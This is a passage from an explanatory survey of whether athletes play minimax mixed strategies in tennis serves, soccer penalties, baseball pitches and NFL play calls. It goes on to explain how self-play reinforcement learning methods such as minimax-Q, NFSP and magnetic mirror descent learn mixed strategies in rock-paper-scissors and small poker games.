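Walker and Wooders test serial independence by counting runs, as do Gauriot and colleagues. A run is an unbroken string of serves in one direction, so left, left, right, left contains three. If a server hits L serves left and R serves right in random order, the expected number of runs is 1 + 2LR/(L + R). The runs test compares the actual number with the distribution that random ordering would produce. Too many runs mean the server switches direction too often, and too few mean the server repeats too often.

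Jimmy Connors, for example, hit 32 first serves left and 46 right from the ad court in his 1982 Wimbledon match against John McEnroe. Random ordering would give about 39 runs of serves in the same direction, but he produced 49, which means he switched direction more often than expected. Pat Cash switched less often than expected at the 1988 Australian Open. He hit 37 serves to each side from the deuce court and produced 28 runs, compared with an expected 38.

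Walker and Wooders rejected random ordering in five of their 40 point games, three times for too much switching and twice for too little. Across all 40, chance would produce as much switching as they found only about once in a thousand times. Gauriot and colleagues also found excess switching in their larger dataset. In men's first serves, 7.0 percent of point games had too much switching and 2.9 percent had too little, compared with the 2.5 percent of each expected by chance.

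The mean correlation between one first serve and the next in the same point game was −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. If a server is equally likely to go left or right after a serve to the left, Gauriot and colleagues' estimates imply that the chance of a second consecutive serve to the right is 0.418 for a man and 0.341 for a woman. These figures somewhat overstate the tendency to switch direction, because short random sequences also have a slightly negative correlation on average. Each serve to the right leaves one fewer among the rest, which produces a correlation of about −0.03 in a sequence of 30. The runs test allows for this, so its rejection of random ordering stands.

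A receiver could gain only a little from the pattern. In the worked example, the correct mix guarantees the server a 65 percent chance of winning the point. After a serve to the right, a man who serves left with probability 0.582 can guarantee only 64.3 percent, and a woman who serves left with probability 0.659 can guarantee only 63.1 percent.

Higher-ranked men switch serve direction less predictably. The estimated chance of a second consecutive serve to the right is about 0.49 for the world's top-ranked man and 0.39 for the man ranked 64th. Among women, ranking makes no measurable difference.

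Switching is not necessarily a mistake if one serve changes the chances of winning on the next. Anderson and colleagues built a model in which a player's chances depend on the score and on the directions of the previous two first serves, and the server can also aim at the receiver's body. They fitted it to ten pairings of elite men, such as Rafael Nadal serving to Novak Djokovic. In nine of them, they rejected the hypothesis that the server was equally likely to win the point with every direction. When they ignored the previous serves, they could reject it in only two. They conclude that earlier researchers missed real differences because they averaged over serves with different histories.

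Anderson and colleagues estimate that Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 percent by always choosing the best direction, provided Djokovic didn't adjust. A gain this large is hard to believe, because the model needs 32 parameters to describe how points turn out and most pairings provide only 100 to 200 service games. Choosing the direction with the best estimate also tends to select estimates that are too high by luck. Anderson and colleagues address this by recalculating the gains with many plausible sets of estimates, and still find an improvement. But when they used a more cautious test on six scores, they rejected equal chances of winning the point in only three of the ten pairings. In eight of the ten, they could not reject the hypothesis that previous serves have no effect on how points turn out. They suggest that receivers may be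 adjusting their positions in a way that cancels this effect.

### Saving the best serve for big points

Depoorter and colleagues object to another kind of pooling, which combines important and unimportant points. Their example is the 1980 Wimbledon final. From the ad court, McEnroe served down the middle, to Borg's stronger forehand, about half the time. At 30–40, when he was one point from losing the game, he did so only about 20 percent of the time. His overall mix looked unpredictable, but Borg could guess where he would serve on important points. By the end of the fourth-set tie-break, Borg was moving toward his backhand side before McEnroe served.

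To test this more widely, they took the ten men who hit the most aces per match among players ranked in the top twenty at some point between 2010 and 2015. They classified first serves as wide, at the body, or down the middle (the T). They also separated pressure points from the rest. These were tie-break points, break points (where the receiver can win the game), and points from which the server could soon face a break point. A single match has too few pressure points to analyze, so they pooled each server's hard-court matches against right-handed opponents with similar rankings and two-handed backhands.

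If the players followed point-by-point minimax, each serve direction would have the same win rate, and the mix of directions would not change under pressure. Depoorter and colleagues reject this at the 1 percent level for all ten servers combined. When they do not separate points by pressure, their combined test of equal win rates is not significant even at the 5 percent level.

Depoorter and colleagues reject minimax for six of the ten players at the 5 percent level, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they ran ten tests on each player and counted any single failure as a rejection. If the tests were independent, a player who randomized perfectly would fail at least one about 40 percent of the time. Four players failed a test at the 1 percent level, which is better evidence, since chance would produce about one such player. Of the 15 failures at the 5 percent level, ten came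 from the 60 tests for changes in the mix and five from the 40 tests for equal win rates.

Pooling matches may also account for some of the change. A server faces more pressure points against stronger returners, and might use a different mix of serve directions against them whatever the score. Comparing pressure points with ordinary ones would then partly be a comparison of different opponents. Gauriot and colleagues avoid this problem by analyzing each match separately, but a single match has too few pressure points to examine.

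John Isner, for example, won 72 percent of ordinary points from the ad court when he served wide and 65 percent when he served down the T, yet he served wide only 38 percent of the time and down the T 56 percent. Under pressure, he served wide 51 percent of the time and down the T 45 percent, and won 75 percent of points with each.

Depoorter and colleagues acknowledge that this may be good strategy. If receivers return a serve better the more they see it, each wide serve makes the next one less effective. Isner should then use it on an ordinary point only when its immediate advantage outweighs that later loss. It would win more often than his other serves on ordinary points, and the gap would shrink on more important points, as it does in his record. Testing this explanation would require knowing how quickly a serve loses its effect, which researchers can't read directly from match records.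 If the explanation is correct, the mistake is treating every point as the same game, and the players may be mixing well in a more complicated one.

### Guessing the next serve

Zhu and Naikar trained machine-learning models to predict the direction of first serves, as a receiver tries to do. For each of ten men and ten women, the models used information available before the point, including how often the player had served in each direction during the match, how often those serves had succeeded, and estimates of fatigue and anxiety. With three directions to choose from, the models were right about 49 percent of the time for men and 44 percent for women.

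That is well above the 33 percent a receiver would get by guessing at random, but players don't use the three directions equally. In Anderson and colleagues' data, Djokovic's first serves to Roger Federer went left 46 percent of the time, right 38 percent and at the body 16 percent. A receiver who always guessed left would be correct 46 percent of the time. Zhu and Naikar's models averaged 47 percent accuracy for Djokovic from the deuce court and 48 percent from the ad court, against a range of opponents. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the models' accuracy comes from how often he uses each direction, and very little from information about which one comes next.

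## Penalty kicks, baseball pitches and football plays

The record of a soccer penalty shows both players' choices, while a tennis record leaves out which side the receiver was guarding. The kicker shoots from 12 yards with only the goalkeeper to beat, and either scores or doesn't. The ball reaches the goal line in about 0.3 seconds, so the kicker and goalkeeper, like a tennis server and receiver, in effect choose at the same time.

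### The penalty kick as a game

Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches, mostly in Spain, Italy and England. Right-footed kickers tend to shoot to the goalkeeper's right, and left-footed kickers to the goalkeeper's left. Palacios-Huerta calls this the kicker's natural side and counts the few shots down the middle as natural too, because players said they found the two equally easy. Kickers scored at these rates:

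| Chance of a goal | Goalkeeper dives to weaker side | Goalkeeper dives to natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to weaker side | 58.30% | 94.97% |
| Kick to natural side | 92.91% | 69.92% |

A kicker who always used the natural side would score 69.9 percent of the time once goalkeepers noticed. To find the equilibrium, let the goalkeeper dive to the weaker side with probability g. The kicker is indifferent when

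94.97 − 36.67g = 69.92 + 22.99g, which gives g = 25.05/59.66 = 0.42.

Either shot then scores 79.6 percent of the time. By the same calculation, the kicker should shoot to the weaker side 38.5 percent of the time. In the actual matches, goalkeepers dived to that side 42.3 percent of the time and kickers shot there 40.0 percent of the time. Kickers therefore chose the weaker side slightly too often, but a goalkeeper who exploited this by always diving there would lower the scoring rate by only half a percentage point.

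### Pooling different opponents

These figures are averages over many pairs of players, and each pair has its own table. A kicker rarely faces the same goalkeeper often enough for anyone to estimate that table. *Strategic Behavior in Risky Competitive Settings* (Sentana, 2021) shows how pooling the pairs can produce a false departure from equilibrium, using two hypothetical pairs. In the first, the kicker should shoot left about half the time and scores 50.5 percent of the time on either side. In the second, the kicker should shoot left only 13 percent of the time and scores 89.5 percent of the time on either side. If a fifth of the kicks come from the first pair, the combined scoring rate is 70 percent on the left and 85 percent on the right, even though both pairs are playing optimally.

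Pooling can also hide mistakes. Suppose a kicker scores 90 percent on the left and 70 percent on the right against tall goalkeepers, and the reverse against short ones. With equal numbers of kicks in each category, the combined rate is 80 percent on both sides. Sentana proves that when all pairs are in equilibrium, pooling does no harm if the player uses the same mix in every pair or the scoring rate is the same in every pair.

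In *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*, Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) studied 459 penalties by more than 100 kickers, which was too few to test most players individually. They therefore looked for predictions that hold for every pair of kicker and goalkeeper, and so also hold when the data are combined. One such prediction is that kickers choose the center more often than goalkeepers do.

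Sentana's formulas for a game with three directions show why. Let a be the chance of scoring on the natural side when the goalkeeper dives there, and b the chance when the goalkeeper goes elsewhere. Let e be the chance of scoring with a shot to the center or the weaker side when the goalkeeper goes elsewhere. In equilibrium, the kicker's probability of choosing the center, divided by the goalkeeper's, is (b − a)/(e − a). This ratio is greater than 1 whenever b is greater than e. An unguarded natural side is then the kicker's best opportunity, so the goalkeeper has to cover it more often and the center less often. The formulas also imply that goalkeepers should dive to the natural side more often than kickers shoot there.

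Both predictions hold in Palacios-Huerta's data. Kickers chose the center 7.5 percent of the time and goalkeepers 1.7 percent. About 53 percent of shots and 58 percent of dives went to the natural side. But these inequalities are a fairly weak test, because many non-equilibrium mixes would also satisfy them.

### Testing individual players

Palacios-Huerta tested 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers individually, each with at least 30 penalties. The tests rejected equal success rates on the two sides at the 5 percent level for three of the 42 players, two of them kickers, when chance alone would produce about two rejections. Penev of Atlético Madrid, for example, scored all 16 of his shots to his weaker side but 18 of 24 to his natural side.

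Players' choices also appeared to be serially independent. The runs test rejected random ordering for two of the 42 players, again about as many as chance would produce. One was Alan Shearer, whose 31 penalties contained 21 runs, when random ordering would give about 15. Most players take part in no more than 15 to 20 penalties a season, and the long gaps might help them forget their last choice. Palacios-Huerta found the same independence in shootouts, where kicks follow one another quickly. However, Science News' *Goalkeepers deceive themselves when facing penalty kicks* describes research from University College London in which goalkeepers in shootouts often dived the wrong way because they saw trends that did not exist.

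The evidence for equal success rates is weaker than it looks. Palacios-Huerta calculates that if goalkeepers had dived to each side equally often, the combined test for kickers would have rejected equal scoring rates with probability 0.70. But in the table above, the kicker's two scoring rates would then differ by only 4.8 percentage points. With 808 kicks spread over 22 players, a standard approximation gives a rejection probability nearer 0.1. For detecting kickers who split their shots evenly, it gives about 0.2, compared with 0.92 in the paper. The same approximation closely reproduces the published figure for Walker and Wooders's tennis test.

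Sentana (2025), in *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, avoided the pooling problem by having junior players take repeated penalties against the same goalkeepers. The 14 kickers and 6 goalkeepers came from the youth teams of AD Alcorcón, a Spanish club, and formed 26 fixed pairs with roughly 10 to 16 kicks each. Sentana calculated a test statistic for each pair and summed these statistics, so each pair could have its own equilibrium. The results were consistent with the theory, although the least experienced goalkeepers tended to copy one another's dives. When Sentana treated all the pairs as one, the tests wrongly rejected equilibrium.

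The earlier version in Sentana's thesis was less favorable. It rejected equal scoring rates for two of the four kickers on the least experienced team. It also found that in most pairs the kicker's direction was related to the goalkeeper's, which shouldn't happen if both choose independently. Neither version had enough kicks per pair to detect small mistakes reliably.

### Whether goalkeepers dive too often

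Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, argued that goalkeepers should stay in the center more often. In the 286 penalties they studied, goalkeepers stopped 33.3 percent of shots when they stayed in the center, 14.2 percent when they dived left and 12.6 percent when they dived right, according to tutor2u's *penalty shoot outs and economic decisions*. These rates should be equal in equilibrium, but goalkeepers did best in the center and stayed there for only about one kick in fifteen. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggest that goalkeepers feel worse about conceding a goal after standing still than after diving.

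The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, points out that kickers would soon aim for the sides if goalkeepers began to stay put. This limits how much goalkeepers could gain, but it doesn't explain why they would ignore a better option now. Singh and Mukherjee (2026), in *Replication*, conclude that diving is not suboptimal and that its high frequency is not evidence of bias.

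The original save rate of 33.3 percent for staying in the center rests on very few kicks. Goalkeepers stayed there for about one in fifteen of the 286 kicks, or about 19, and saved about six. In Palacios-Huerta's larger dataset, they stayed in the center for about 24 kicks and conceded about 22 goals, which is worse than they did by diving. Both samples are too small to settle the question, but together they give little reason to think that professional goalkeepers are making an obvious mistake.

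### Three million pitches

In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt (2009) suspected that studies of professional sport had supported the theory partly because their samples were small. So they studied baseball and American football, which gave them far more decisions to analyze.

A baseball pitcher can throw a fastball or one of several slower or curving pitches, and the batter has very little time to tell which is coming. Kovash and Levitt analyzed 3,110,429 pitches from 2002 to 2006, about 65 percent of them fastballs. They measured batters' success with a version of a statistic called OPS that scores an out as 0, a walk as 1, a single as 2, and so on up to 5 for a home run. Batters averaged 0.753 when a fastball ended their turn and 0.620 when another pitch did, so fastballs had worse results for pitchers.

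Some of that gap comes from pooling different situations. Pitchers throw more fastballs when the count of balls and strikes favors the batter, who would do well against any pitch. Kovash and Levitt therefore compared pitches thrown by the same pitcher to the same batter on the same count. Fastballs still did worse than changeups, a slower pitch, by 0.073, while sliders and curveballs had results much closer to those of changeups. If a team threw ten percentage points fewer fastballs and batters did not adjust, it would allow about 15 fewer runs a season, a 2 percent reduction.

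Pitchers also switched pitch types too often. Kovash and Levitt compared cases in which the same pitcher had reached the same count against the same batter with the same number of each type of pitch, thrown in a different order. A fastball was 4.1 percentage points less likely if the previous pitch had been a fastball.

### Running and passing in American football

In American football, the team with the ball has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards, and on each play it either runs with the ball or passes it. Kovash and Levitt studied 127,885 plays from the National Football League (NFL). They estimated how many points each position on the field was worth, then measured how much each play improved the team's position compared with the average play from the same situation. Passes earned 0.066 points more than runs, and 0.075 to 0.083 more after adjustments for factors such as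 the score and the teams.

As in tennis, unequal returns mean the other side has the wrong mix. Defenses were not guarding against the pass enough, and offenses were not passing enough to exploit this. A team that raised its share of passes from 56 to 70 percent would gain about 0.63 points a game if defenses did not respond.

Teams were also about ten percentage points less likely to pass after a pass than after a run. The difference was 14.5 points when the previous play had gone badly and 2.5 points when it had gone well.

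Kovash and Levitt estimate that correcting both kinds of mistake could be worth up to two wins a season to a baseball team and more than half a win to a football team. They acknowledge that their estimates for unequal returns are upper limits, because opponents would adjust. Their estimate for switching in football, about one point a game, is also too high on their own assumptions. They assume that a play gains an average of 4.5 yards when the defense expects runs and passes equally, 2.25 yards when it is certain of the right play, and 6.75 yards when it is certain of the wrong one, with the gain changing proportionally in between. If 60 percent of plays are runs and the defense knows it, a run should then gain 4.05 yards, but they use 3.6. They also assume a 60-40 split between the two plays, but a difference of ten percentage points in play choice after a pass and after a run implies a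 split of about 55-45. With both corrections, the offense loses about 0.02 yards per play instead of 0.18.

The baseball estimate for switching, 10 to 15 runs a season, has a similar problem. It counts what batters gain by expecting the right pitch but not what they lose when a different one comes. The switching is real in both sports, but teams probably lose much less from it than Kovash and Levitt thought.

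*Minimax on the gridiron* (Emara, Owens and colleagues, 2014) examined directly whether excessive switching loses yards, using 3,455 NFL games from the 2000 through 2012 seasons. It too found excessive switching. A pass gained 0.21 to 0.24 yards more after another pass than after a run, and a run gained 0.13 to 0.15 yards more after another run than after a pass, though the evidence for runs was weaker. This suggests that defenses expect the offense to switch and that teams would do better by repeating themselves more often. The pattern was strongest on second down. On third down there was little excess switching, and it had no detectable effect on yards gained.

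McGarrity and Linnen had reached the opposite conclusion in a smaller study of first downs with ten yards to go. They looked at 11 teams in one season and could reject serial independence for only one. Emara and colleagues had far more plays, so they could detect patterns that the earlier study might have missed.

### Other explanations

Caution doesn't seem to explain most of the gap between passing and running. Passing is riskier. In Kovash and Levitt's data, 4.8 percent of passes led to a fumble or an interception, which usually gives the ball to the other team, compared with 1.5 percent of runs. A team protecting a lead late in a game might sensibly accept fewer points on average in return for less risk. But the advantage of passing was largest in the first half, when there is least reason to protect a lead, and smallest in the fourth quarter.

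The comparison between passes and runs also depends on the measure used. Emara and colleagues found that passes gained an average of 6.2 yards and runs 4.3, but that runs were slightly more likely to succeed by a conventional standard based on the yards a team needs. Average yardage gives a lot of weight to a few long passes. Kovash and Levitt's points measure is better for comparing passes with runs, although it depends on their estimates of what each field position is worth.

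Fatigue could explain why teams switch, since players may need a rest after a demanding play, but it can't easily explain why repeated plays gain more yards. Emara and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that coaches avoid repeating themselves because fans and owners would call them predictable. They reach this view by ruling out alternatives and have no direct evidence of what coaches were thinking. Coaches might also repeat a type of play when they spot a weakness in that day's opponent, which would make repeated plays look better than they are. Adjusting for how well each team did on average in that game only partly solves this problem.

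Errors in classifying pitches probably don't explain the baseball results. A second company's records agreed with Kovash and Levitt's on whether a pitch was a fastball about 94 percent of the time, and the agreement did not depend on how the pitch turned out. It is harder to rule out errors from treating different situations as the same. A pitcher may throw more fastballs when tired and also be easier to hit. In football, players often change the play after seeing how the defense has lined up. The two sides then don't choose simultaneously, so passes and runs can have different average returns even if every decision is correct.

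### Where play comes closest to equilibrium

Penalties are a simpler problem than pitches or football plays. The kicker and goalkeeper have few options, start from the same positions each time and see the result immediately. A football coach chooses among hundreds of plays in situations that rarely repeat exactly, and a good choice may not lead to points until several plays later. Professionals may learn the right mix more easily in a simple game with quick feedback. The long gaps between penalties may also make it easier to avoid patterns.

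The comparison can't separate the effects of these features from each other or from the difference in sample size. Men's tennis serves passed a very sensitive test of equal win rates with far more data than any penalty study, so sample size is not the whole explanation. But tennis players also switched too often, which leaves penalties as the only one of these contests in which choices looked serially independent. Palacios-Huerta's joint test of all 42 players would probably have detected switching as strong as in American football, but it would probably have missed the weaker switching found in baseball.

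## Self-play learners in rock-paper-scissors and small hidden-information games

Athletes learn their mixes from years of play against other people. A computer program can learn by self-play, training against itself or its own earlier versions. Its policy gives a probability for each available action based on what it has observed, and a random number generator then picks the action. The program therefore has no tendency to switch too often, and the hard part is finding the right probabilities. In a small enough game, researchers can also calculate exactly how exploitable the program's policy is, which they can't do for a tennis player.

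### Storing a mix

Many programs that learn from rewards estimate how good each action is. The standard method, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and playing well afterward. The program takes the action with the highest estimate. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network. During training, the program also occasionally takes a completely random action to explore, but this doesn't give it a useful mixed strategy.

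In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A program that always takes its highest-valued action makes one fixed choice, so a best response beats it every time and its exploitability is 1, the worst possible. More accurate value estimates don't help, because all three actions have an expected value of zero at equilibrium, and these equal values don't show how often to choose each action. If winning with rock is instead worth 2 and losing to it −2, the equilibrium becomes one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors, but all three actions still have an expected value of zero against it.

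A program can represent a mixed strategy if it stores the probabilities of actions separately from their values. The usual way is a softmax policy, in which the network outputs a number z, called a logit, for each action, and the action's probability is proportional to e^z. Logits of 0, 0.69 and 0 give the probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter from the modified game. Policy gradient methods adjust these logits directly, making an action more likely when it earns more than expected. The best known, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

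An early alternative kept the values and changed what the program does with them. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced minimax-Q, which stores a value Q(s, a, o) for every combination of the program's action a and the opponent's action o. Ordinary Q-learning takes the value of a situation to be its highest action value. Minimax-Q treats the stored values as the payoff table of a small zero-sum game and uses the value of that game:

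V(s) = max over π of (min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o)),

where π is a set of probabilities and the sum runs over the program's actions. After each move, the program shifts Q(s, a, o) toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next situation. In rock-paper-scissors the nine entries settle at 1, 0 and −1, and solving the table gives one third for each action.

Littman demonstrated minimax-Q on a simple game whose optimal policy is probabilistic. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman says that the original experiments showed advantages over standard Q-learning. But minimax-Q assumes that both players can see the current situation and that the program can observe the opponent's actions. In poker, the value of a call depends on cards the player can't see, so solving one table per situation is not enough.

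### Continuous actions

A softmax has to list every action, which is impossible when the action is a bet of any size or a kick at any angle. Instead, the network often outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, or bell curve, from which the action is drawn. But a Gaussian has only one peak. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians*, give the example of an equilibrium that mixes evenly between −1 and 1. A sample from a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation falls within 0.1 of either number less than 10 percent of the time, and the Gaussian's most likely action is 0, which the equilibrium never uses.

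Kubíček and colleagues therefore have the network output several Gaussians and a softmax over them. The program draws a Gaussian, then draws an action from it. One of their test games has an equilibrium that plays −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. Two narrow Gaussians could represent this almost perfectly, but training may not find them. If both start above 1, small adjustments are unlikely to move one of them to −1. With three Gaussians, the method found the equilibrium reliably. A softmax over a fixed grid of actions can't get arbitrarily close to this equilibrium unless the grid includes −1 and 1.

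Other equilibria spread their probability over a whole interval, and a small number of Gaussians can only approximate them. Adding more Gaussians improves the approximation but increases the number of games needed for training. A randomized policy network, which Martin and Sandholm introduced in 2023, avoids this limit by taking random numbers as part of its input and outputting an action directly. The version Kubíček and colleagues tested takes 16 random numbers. Different random numbers produce different actions, so the distribution is implicit in the network's weights and can take any shape the architecture allows. But the network never outputs a probability, so the only way to find out how often it takes a certain action is to run it many times and count.

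### Circling around one third

Self-play can fail to find the right mix even when the program can store it. For example, a program might train by repeatedly switching to the best response to its current strategy. If it starts with rock, it moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and its exploitability is 1 at every step.

Smaller adjustments produce a smoother version of the same cycle. Suppose the program holds a probability for each action and, after each round of self-play, multiplies each one by e^(ηq), where q is the action's expected payoff against the current policy and η is the step size. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This is equivalent to adding ηq to each logit. Starting from 50 percent rock, with η = 1, the program's policy changes as follows:

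| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 21.1% | 60.7% | 18.2% | 0.40 |
| 9 | 14.2% | 10.3% | 75.5% | 0.65 |
| 14 | 86.9% | 6.5% | 6.6% | 0.80 |

Paper does well while rock is common, so paper becomes common, which favors scissors and then rock again. The policy circles the equilibrium and gets farther from it each time around. The product of the three probabilities, which is greatest when each is one third, falls with every update.

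Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the rule becomes the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution, and the product stays constant, so the policy circles forever at the same distance. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove a more general result for zero-sum evolutionary games. If the game has an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. If it has no such equilibrium, the actions that no equilibrium uses die out.

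The circling policy is still useful because its average over time approaches the equilibrium. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) proves this for a broad class of games with an equilibrium that uses every action, including some whose payoffs change over time.

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, a player chooses the best response in each round to the average of the opponent's past choices. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors against its own history, starts with rock, and keeps its current action when two actions are tied. It plays rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, and each later run is three rounds longer than the one before. After 976 rounds it has played rock 325 times, paper 351 times and scissors 300 times. A player who drew randomly from those proportions would have an exploitability of only 0.027. But the program has just played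 paper 75 times in a row and is about to play scissors 78 times in a row, so an opponent who watched it would win almost every round.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Convergence can be slow. In this example, halving the exploitability of the average takes about four times as many rounds.

The guarantee can fail when the game isn't zero-sum. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) describes this for rock-paper-scissors under best-reply dynamics, a continuous-time relative of fictitious play. If the product of the three gains from winning is greater than the product of the three losses, the path spirals in to equilibrium. If the product of the losses is greater, the path cycles forever without approaching equilibrium, as in the unstable game that Cason and colleagues gave to their laboratory subjects.

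### Keeping an average in a neural network

Three counters are enough to store the average strategy for rock-paper-scissors. For a larger game, the learner at each stage is a neural network with many thousands of weights, and averaging the weights of two networks generally does not average their behavior. The program could save every past network and pick one at random at the start of each game, but the collection would keep growing.

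When past strategies are averaged, the probabilities at each decision point must be weighted by how often each strategy's own choices lead there. Suppose one strategy reaches a decision in 90 percent of games and always bluffs there, while another reaches it in 10 percent of games and never bluffs. A player who picks one of the two with equal probability before each game will bluff in 90 percent of the games that reach that decision, whereas a simple average would give 50 percent. The weighting converts a mixed strategy into the equivalent behavior strategy guaranteed by Kuhn's theorem.

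Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, solved the problem by training a second network to imitate the first. Their method, neural fictitious self-play, or NFSP, works as follows:

- A best-response network uses Q-learning to estimate the value of each action against the other player's recent behavior. It acts almost greedily.
- An average network learns to predict what the best-response network has done over the whole of training. It outputs probabilities.
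- Before each game, the program decides which network will play. It uses the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the average network otherwise. It adds its choices to the average network's training data only when the best-response network is playing.

Because the program follows one network for the whole game, decisions enter the data as often as the best-response strategy reaches them, which gives the correct weighting. The average must also cover all of training, but the memory has limited space, so NFSP uses reservoir sampling. Once the memory is full with N choices, the t-th choice is stored with probability N/t and replaces a random old one. Every choice made so far is then equally likely to be in the memory. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent choices, learning diverged.

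The 0.1 probability of playing the best response is a compromise. If the program always played its average strategy, it would generate no best responses to include in that average. If it played the best response too often, its opponent would face a rapidly changing target. Learning stalled when Heinrich and Silver raised the probability to 0.5.

They tested NFSP on Leduc poker, a game with six cards and two rounds of betting, and it reached an exploitability of 0.06. For comparison, *BluffJAX* (2026) gives 2.37 for a player who acts uniformly at random. To calculate exploitability, some researchers add the two players' losses and others average them, but that factor of two is small compared with the gap between these scores.

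DQN's greedy strategy remained highly exploitable, as expected. Heinrich and Silver also trained a network to imitate DQN's average past behavior, without letting that network play. More surprisingly, this average strategy also remained highly exploitable and did not approach equilibrium. They attribute this to DQN generating less varied and less stable data than NFSP. DQN plays greedily, so it visits a narrow range of situations and its behavior changes abruptly, while NFSP mostly plays a slowly changing average strategy.

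A deterministic version of the average strategy can still do better in a match. In limit Texas hold'em, a full-sized poker game, NFSP's average strategy lost about 50 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand to SmooCT, an established program. A version that always took the average network's most probable action lost only about 20 thousandths. This version avoids mistakes that the network would make with small probability, and SmooCT was not trained to exploit its predictability. The match therefore doesn't show how either version would do against a best response.

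### Pulling the policy toward a reference

The second network would be unnecessary if the current policy, often called the last iterate, converged by itself. Regularization can make it do so by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, study a method of this kind called magnetic mirror descent. At each decision point, it replaces the current policy π_t with the policy π that maximizes

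Σ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t).

Here KL(π, ρ) is the sum of π(a) ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) over all actions. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The first term is the expected payoff. The second pulls the policy toward the reference ρ, which Sokota and colleagues call the magnet, with strength α. The third keeps the new policy close to the current one, and a larger η allows larger steps. The solution is

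π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [π_t(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1+αη)).

If the reference is uniform, the update adds ηq to each logit and then divides all the logits by 1 + αη. With α = 0, this is the rule that spiraled outward above.

The division damps the cycle. When the policy is close to one third each, an update with η = 1 and no regularization turns it 30 degrees around the equilibrium and moves it about 15 percent farther away. With α = 0.5, the update then divides the distance by 1.5, for a net reduction of 23 percent. If the policy starts again from 50 percent rock, its most common action has a probability of 39 percent after four updates. After six, the policy is 30 percent rock, 35 percent paper and 35 percent scissors.

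Rock-paper-scissors hides the cost of regularization, because the uniform reference happens to be the equilibrium. The version in which rock wins 2 does not have this coincidence. With a fixed α, the method's resting point satisfies π(a) ∝ e^(q(a)/α), which gives these policies:

| Strength α | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.2% | 38.9% | 23.9% | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 49.7% | 23.5% | 0.034 |
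| 0.01 | 25.2% | 50.0% | 24.8% | 0.0035 |
| Equilibrium | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |

Under strong regularization, the program plays paper well under the correct 50 percent of the time, as if randomness itself earned a reward. Its strategy settles at a quantal response equilibrium, the same noisy equilibrium that economists fit to people's choices in the laboratory. The inverse of the regularization strength, 1/α, corresponds to the precision λ in that equilibrium.

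A very small α from the start would make learning slow. Sokota and colleagues prove convergence to the regularized solution if η is at most α/L², where L is the largest payoff in a simple matrix game. This condition isn't necessary, since the example with α = 0.5 converged without meeting it. When the condition holds, the distance to the solution, measured by a relative of the KL term, shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per update. In the modified game L is 2, so with the largest η the condition allows, the distance is guaranteed to halve about every 280 updates when α is 0.1 and every 28,000 when α is 0.01. One solution is to begin with a strong pull, which quickly stops the cycling, and weaken it as the policy settles.

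Another approach is to keep α fixed and move the reference. Once the policy has settled, the program makes it the new reference and continues. The penalty disappears when the policy equals its reference, so once both are at an equilibrium, they stay there whatever the value of α. Sokota and colleagues tried both approaches on four small games, including Leduc poker. With both approaches, the current policy itself approached equilibrium. The results were competitive with counterfactual regret minimization, the standard method for solving poker, although an improved version, CFR+, did best. In Leduc, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while an earlier regularized method took about 200,000.

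The theory behind a changing penalty is less complete. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved a convergence result for a moving reference in *NashPG*. If the program solves each regularized game exactly before moving the reference, every move brings it closer to equilibrium, provided the game has an equilibrium that satisfies a technical condition. The proof requires a calculation over the entire game. The version they train with neural networks uses sampled games instead and has no such guarantee. Despite the *NashPG* proof, *NashDreamer* (2026) states that no convergence results are known for magnetic mirror descent when the reference moves or the penalty weakens.

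Kubíček and colleagues use a moving reference for their mixtures of Gaussians, with one penalty on the choice of Gaussian and another on its mean and spread. The mixture came close to equilibrium in all four sequential games they tested, while PPO with a single Gaussian did so only in Leduc. The mixture also outperformed NFSP. It matched or beat the final strategies of policy-space response oracles, a method that trains a growing population of strategies, with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. Given more time, policy-space response oracles got closer to equilibrium, because each new strategy added another Gaussian.

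### Seven thousand training runs

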